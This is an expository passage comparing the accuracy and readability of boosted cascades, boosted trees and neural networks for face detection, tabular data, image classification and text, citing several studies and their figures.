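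Not every network beats the cascade. In a separate comparison of free software that Merkle and colleagues cite, a small network from Dlib scored 28.6, while OpenCV's boosted cascade scored 30.7. A good network can also be small. One in their list takes up 0.6 megabytes and scores 91.9 on the easy subset. If each connection strength takes four bytes, the network has about 150,000 of them, which is more than anyone could read through, though few people would read through 6,060 stumps either.

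The gap is smaller under easier conditions. *Real-time AdaBoost cascade face tracker based on likelihood map and optical flow* (2022) reports detection rates of 86.8 percent for Viola-Jones and 99.2 percent for MTCNN on videos made for testing head tracking.

Merkle and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many programs still used the Viola-Jones detector, although it needs a roughly frontal face. In the textbook's example, OpenCV's ready-made cascade finds all three astronauts in a photograph of the Apollo 11 crew, but it also falsely detects a face in the fabric of Buzz Aldrin's sleeve.

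Speed is no longer always a reason to choose a boosted cascade. *Facial Expression Recognition System Using DNN Accelerator with Multi-threading on FPGA* (2025) reports 798 milliseconds per image for a boosted cascade and 42 for a neural network. The cascade ran on an ordinary processor and the network on a specialised one, so the difference reflects the hardware more than the methods.

### Better boosted detectors are harder to read

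In the same 2025 test, the cascade had an average precision of 53.1 and the network 91.7 on 205 photographs known as AFW. But a boosted detector could match a good network on these photographs. Li and colleagues had reported 97.1 for HeadHunter, which is boosted, and 96.7 for their own networks, or 98.0 after they corrected the scoring by hand.

HeadHunter did so with more complicated parts. It has 22 face templates for different poses, and its features measure colour and the direction of edges as well as brightness. A typical feature is therefore no longer a simple brightness comparison such as "the eyes are darker than the cheeks".

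Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2017), in *To Boost or Not to Boost?*, tested how accurate boosted trees could become with larger trees, more training data and up to 4,096 trees per detector. On one pedestrian detection test, their best detector missed 9.7 percent of pedestrians by the main measure, compared with 9.3 percent for a system that included a deep network. By a stricter measure, it missed 18.3 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for that system. For faces, a detector with trees up to nine questions deep found 93.4 percent of the FDDB faces at 2,000 false detections, which was competitive with networks at the time.

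A tree nine questions deep can have 512 end points, so 4,096 such trees could have about two million. Each path can also combine nine features, so the model can't be drawn as one curve per feature. These detectors used deeper trees to keep up with networks in accuracy, and so lost the property that makes boosted stumps readable.

In the pedestrian tests, boosted trees also stopped improving once they were five or six questions deep, even with more data. Adding mirror images of the training examples, a standard way to get more data, sometimes made the detector worse. Ohn-Bar and Trivedi contrast this with neural networks, which kept benefiting from more layers and more data.

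### Boosted trees on tables of data

Boosting does better on tables, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column a quantity, such as age. Seet and colleagues point out that swapping two columns loses no information. In an image, it matters which pixels are next to each other, and networks can use that arrangement. A table has no such structure, so a model that treats each feature separately loses less than it would on an image.

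Drawing on earlier comparisons, Seet and colleagues wrote in 2026 that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. They also consider additive models competitive with deep networks on such data, particularly when data sets are small. Some combinations of trees and networks can beat boosted trees but are harder to interpret.

Pretrained networks have weakened the general claim. Developers train models such as TabPFN on a very large number of artificial tables, and the network can then make predictions for a new table without the usual training. These networks have beaten carefully tuned boosted trees on many small data sets.

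Most of these comparisons use ordinary boosted trees, which Rudin and Caruana's group count among the models that people can't easily understand, so a win for boosted trees isn't necessarily a win for readable models. A more relevant measure is how much accuracy people lose when they limit each voter to one feature or allow only a few pairs of features.

The accuracy lost by choosing the more readable model can be negligible, as with Kaur and colleagues' two census models, or very large, as in Friedman and colleagues' artificial problem with paired features, where stumps made more than twice as many mistakes as small trees. Anyone can measure the loss for a particular table of data by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors on new cases.

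### Voting networks

If voting makes a model readable, one might hope to replace a large network with a vote of small ones. Rambhatla, Jones and Chellappa (2021), in *To Boost or not to Boost*, compared the two options. (Jones is the Jones of the Viola-Jones detector, and the title is almost the same as that of the 2017 paper on trees.)

They began with decision trees, using rectangle features much like those of the face detector. Boosted ensembles of 20 trees classified new images better than single trees with the same total number of end points. On the harder image sets, larger single trees did better on the training images but worse on new ones.

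A vote of trees can also produce more distinct outputs than a single tree of the same size. Two trees with four end points each can produce 16 different sums, because any output of the first can go with any output of the second. One tree with eight end points has only eight outputs.

This advantage disappears with networks. Two small networks placed side by side, with no connections between them and a last layer that adds their outputs, form a single network with as many connection strengths as the two have together. A single network can therefore compute anything that a vote of smaller networks can, without being larger than they are combined.

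This doesn't prove that training will find a better single network, so Rambhatla and colleagues tested whether it does. They boosted a small network for ten rounds and compared the result with one wider network of about the same total size. With AdaBoost and the standard training method, the single network was more accurate by 5.8 percentage points on images of 10 kinds of object, 12 points on images of 100 kinds, and 0.1 points on photographs of house numbers. They also tried two other boosting algorithms and two other network designs. The boosted ensemble was more accurate only once, by 0.46 points on the house numbers.

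A vote of 50 small networks correctly classified 77.0 percent of images showing 10 kinds of object, while a single network of nearly the same total size correctly classified 85.8 percent. The single network had more layers than the small ones, so its design may explain some of the gap. Rambhatla and colleagues add that boosting improves on each of the small networks. They also found that making a single network larger may not help more than boosting does when the network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

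These results give less reason to hope that splitting networks into voters will make them readable. Splitting removes the connections between the parts and their joint training, and at least one of these presumably makes the single network more accurate. The resulting ensemble is less accurate, and it is still hard to read because each voter is a network with thousands of connection strengths. A list of votes would show which networks output "cat" but not why.

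The voting weights wouldn't help much either. Rambhatla and colleagues got the best results with the weight 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), where r measures how well a network did in its round, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect confidence in the right answers. Any network that does better than guessing has a weight between 0.5 and 0.73. The largest weight is at most about one and a half times the smallest, so it would make little sense to examine only the networks with the largest weights.

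Neural additive models and OpenAI's networks with few connections are easier to read than an ensemble of networks that vote, but they too have drawbacks. Neural additive models are less flexible, and OpenAI's networks need more computing power.

### Named quantities, pixels and text

Whether a readable model must be less accurate depends largely on the input, which is why Rudin's argument for readable models applies to meaningful features but not to images. A small example shows why pixels are harder for such models.

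Suppose a model should answer "edge" when exactly one of two pixels is bright. An additive model has two numbers for each pixel, one for bright and one for dark, and it scores a case by adding one number per pixel. The two cases with an edge (bright-dark and dark-bright) together use each of the four numbers once, and so do the two cases without an edge (both bright and both dark). Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so no choice of numbers can put both edge cases above a threshold and both of the others below it.

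A term for the pair of pixels would solve this, but a window of 24 by 24 pixels has 165,600 pairs, 160 times as many as the pneumonia data has. Friedman and colleagues' problem shows that the same difficulty can arise in a table. But a patient's age helps predict the risk of dying even by itself, while the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in predicting whether a window contains a face.

People can also design better features. If the model receives the difference between the two pixels, two stumps are enough, one for each direction of the edge. Viola and Jones did something similar with rectangle features, and it worked well for upright faces seen from the front.

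Boosted trees work less well for more varied objects. *An Empirical Analysis of Boosting Deep Networks* (Rambhatla, Jones and Chellappa, 2022) plots the accuracy of tree models on images of 10 kinds of object, and none got much more than half of the images right. The best networks above got more than 85 percent right. The ensembles had only 20 trees, and more might have helped, but they would have had to close a very large gap.

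Text falls somewhere in between, because words have meanings of their own but also depend on one another. Rules about single words can't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but BoosTexter's rules about adjacent pairs can. Single words are often enough for sorting news stories by topic. Other tasks depend on how words far apart in a text relate to each other, and a list of rules for every relevant combination would soon become unmanageable. Seet and colleagues do not expect decision trees to outperform networks on language or images when there is a lot of data.

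People can sometimes turn an image problem into a table of measurements. The breast tumour data in Caraker and colleagues' tests, for example, consist of measurements from images of cells, such as the perimeter and area of the nuclei. A readable model can use these measurements, and a doctor can check how it uses them. But its explanations start from the measurements, so they can't reveal a mistake in how someone outlined a nucleus, or anything in the image that nobody measured.
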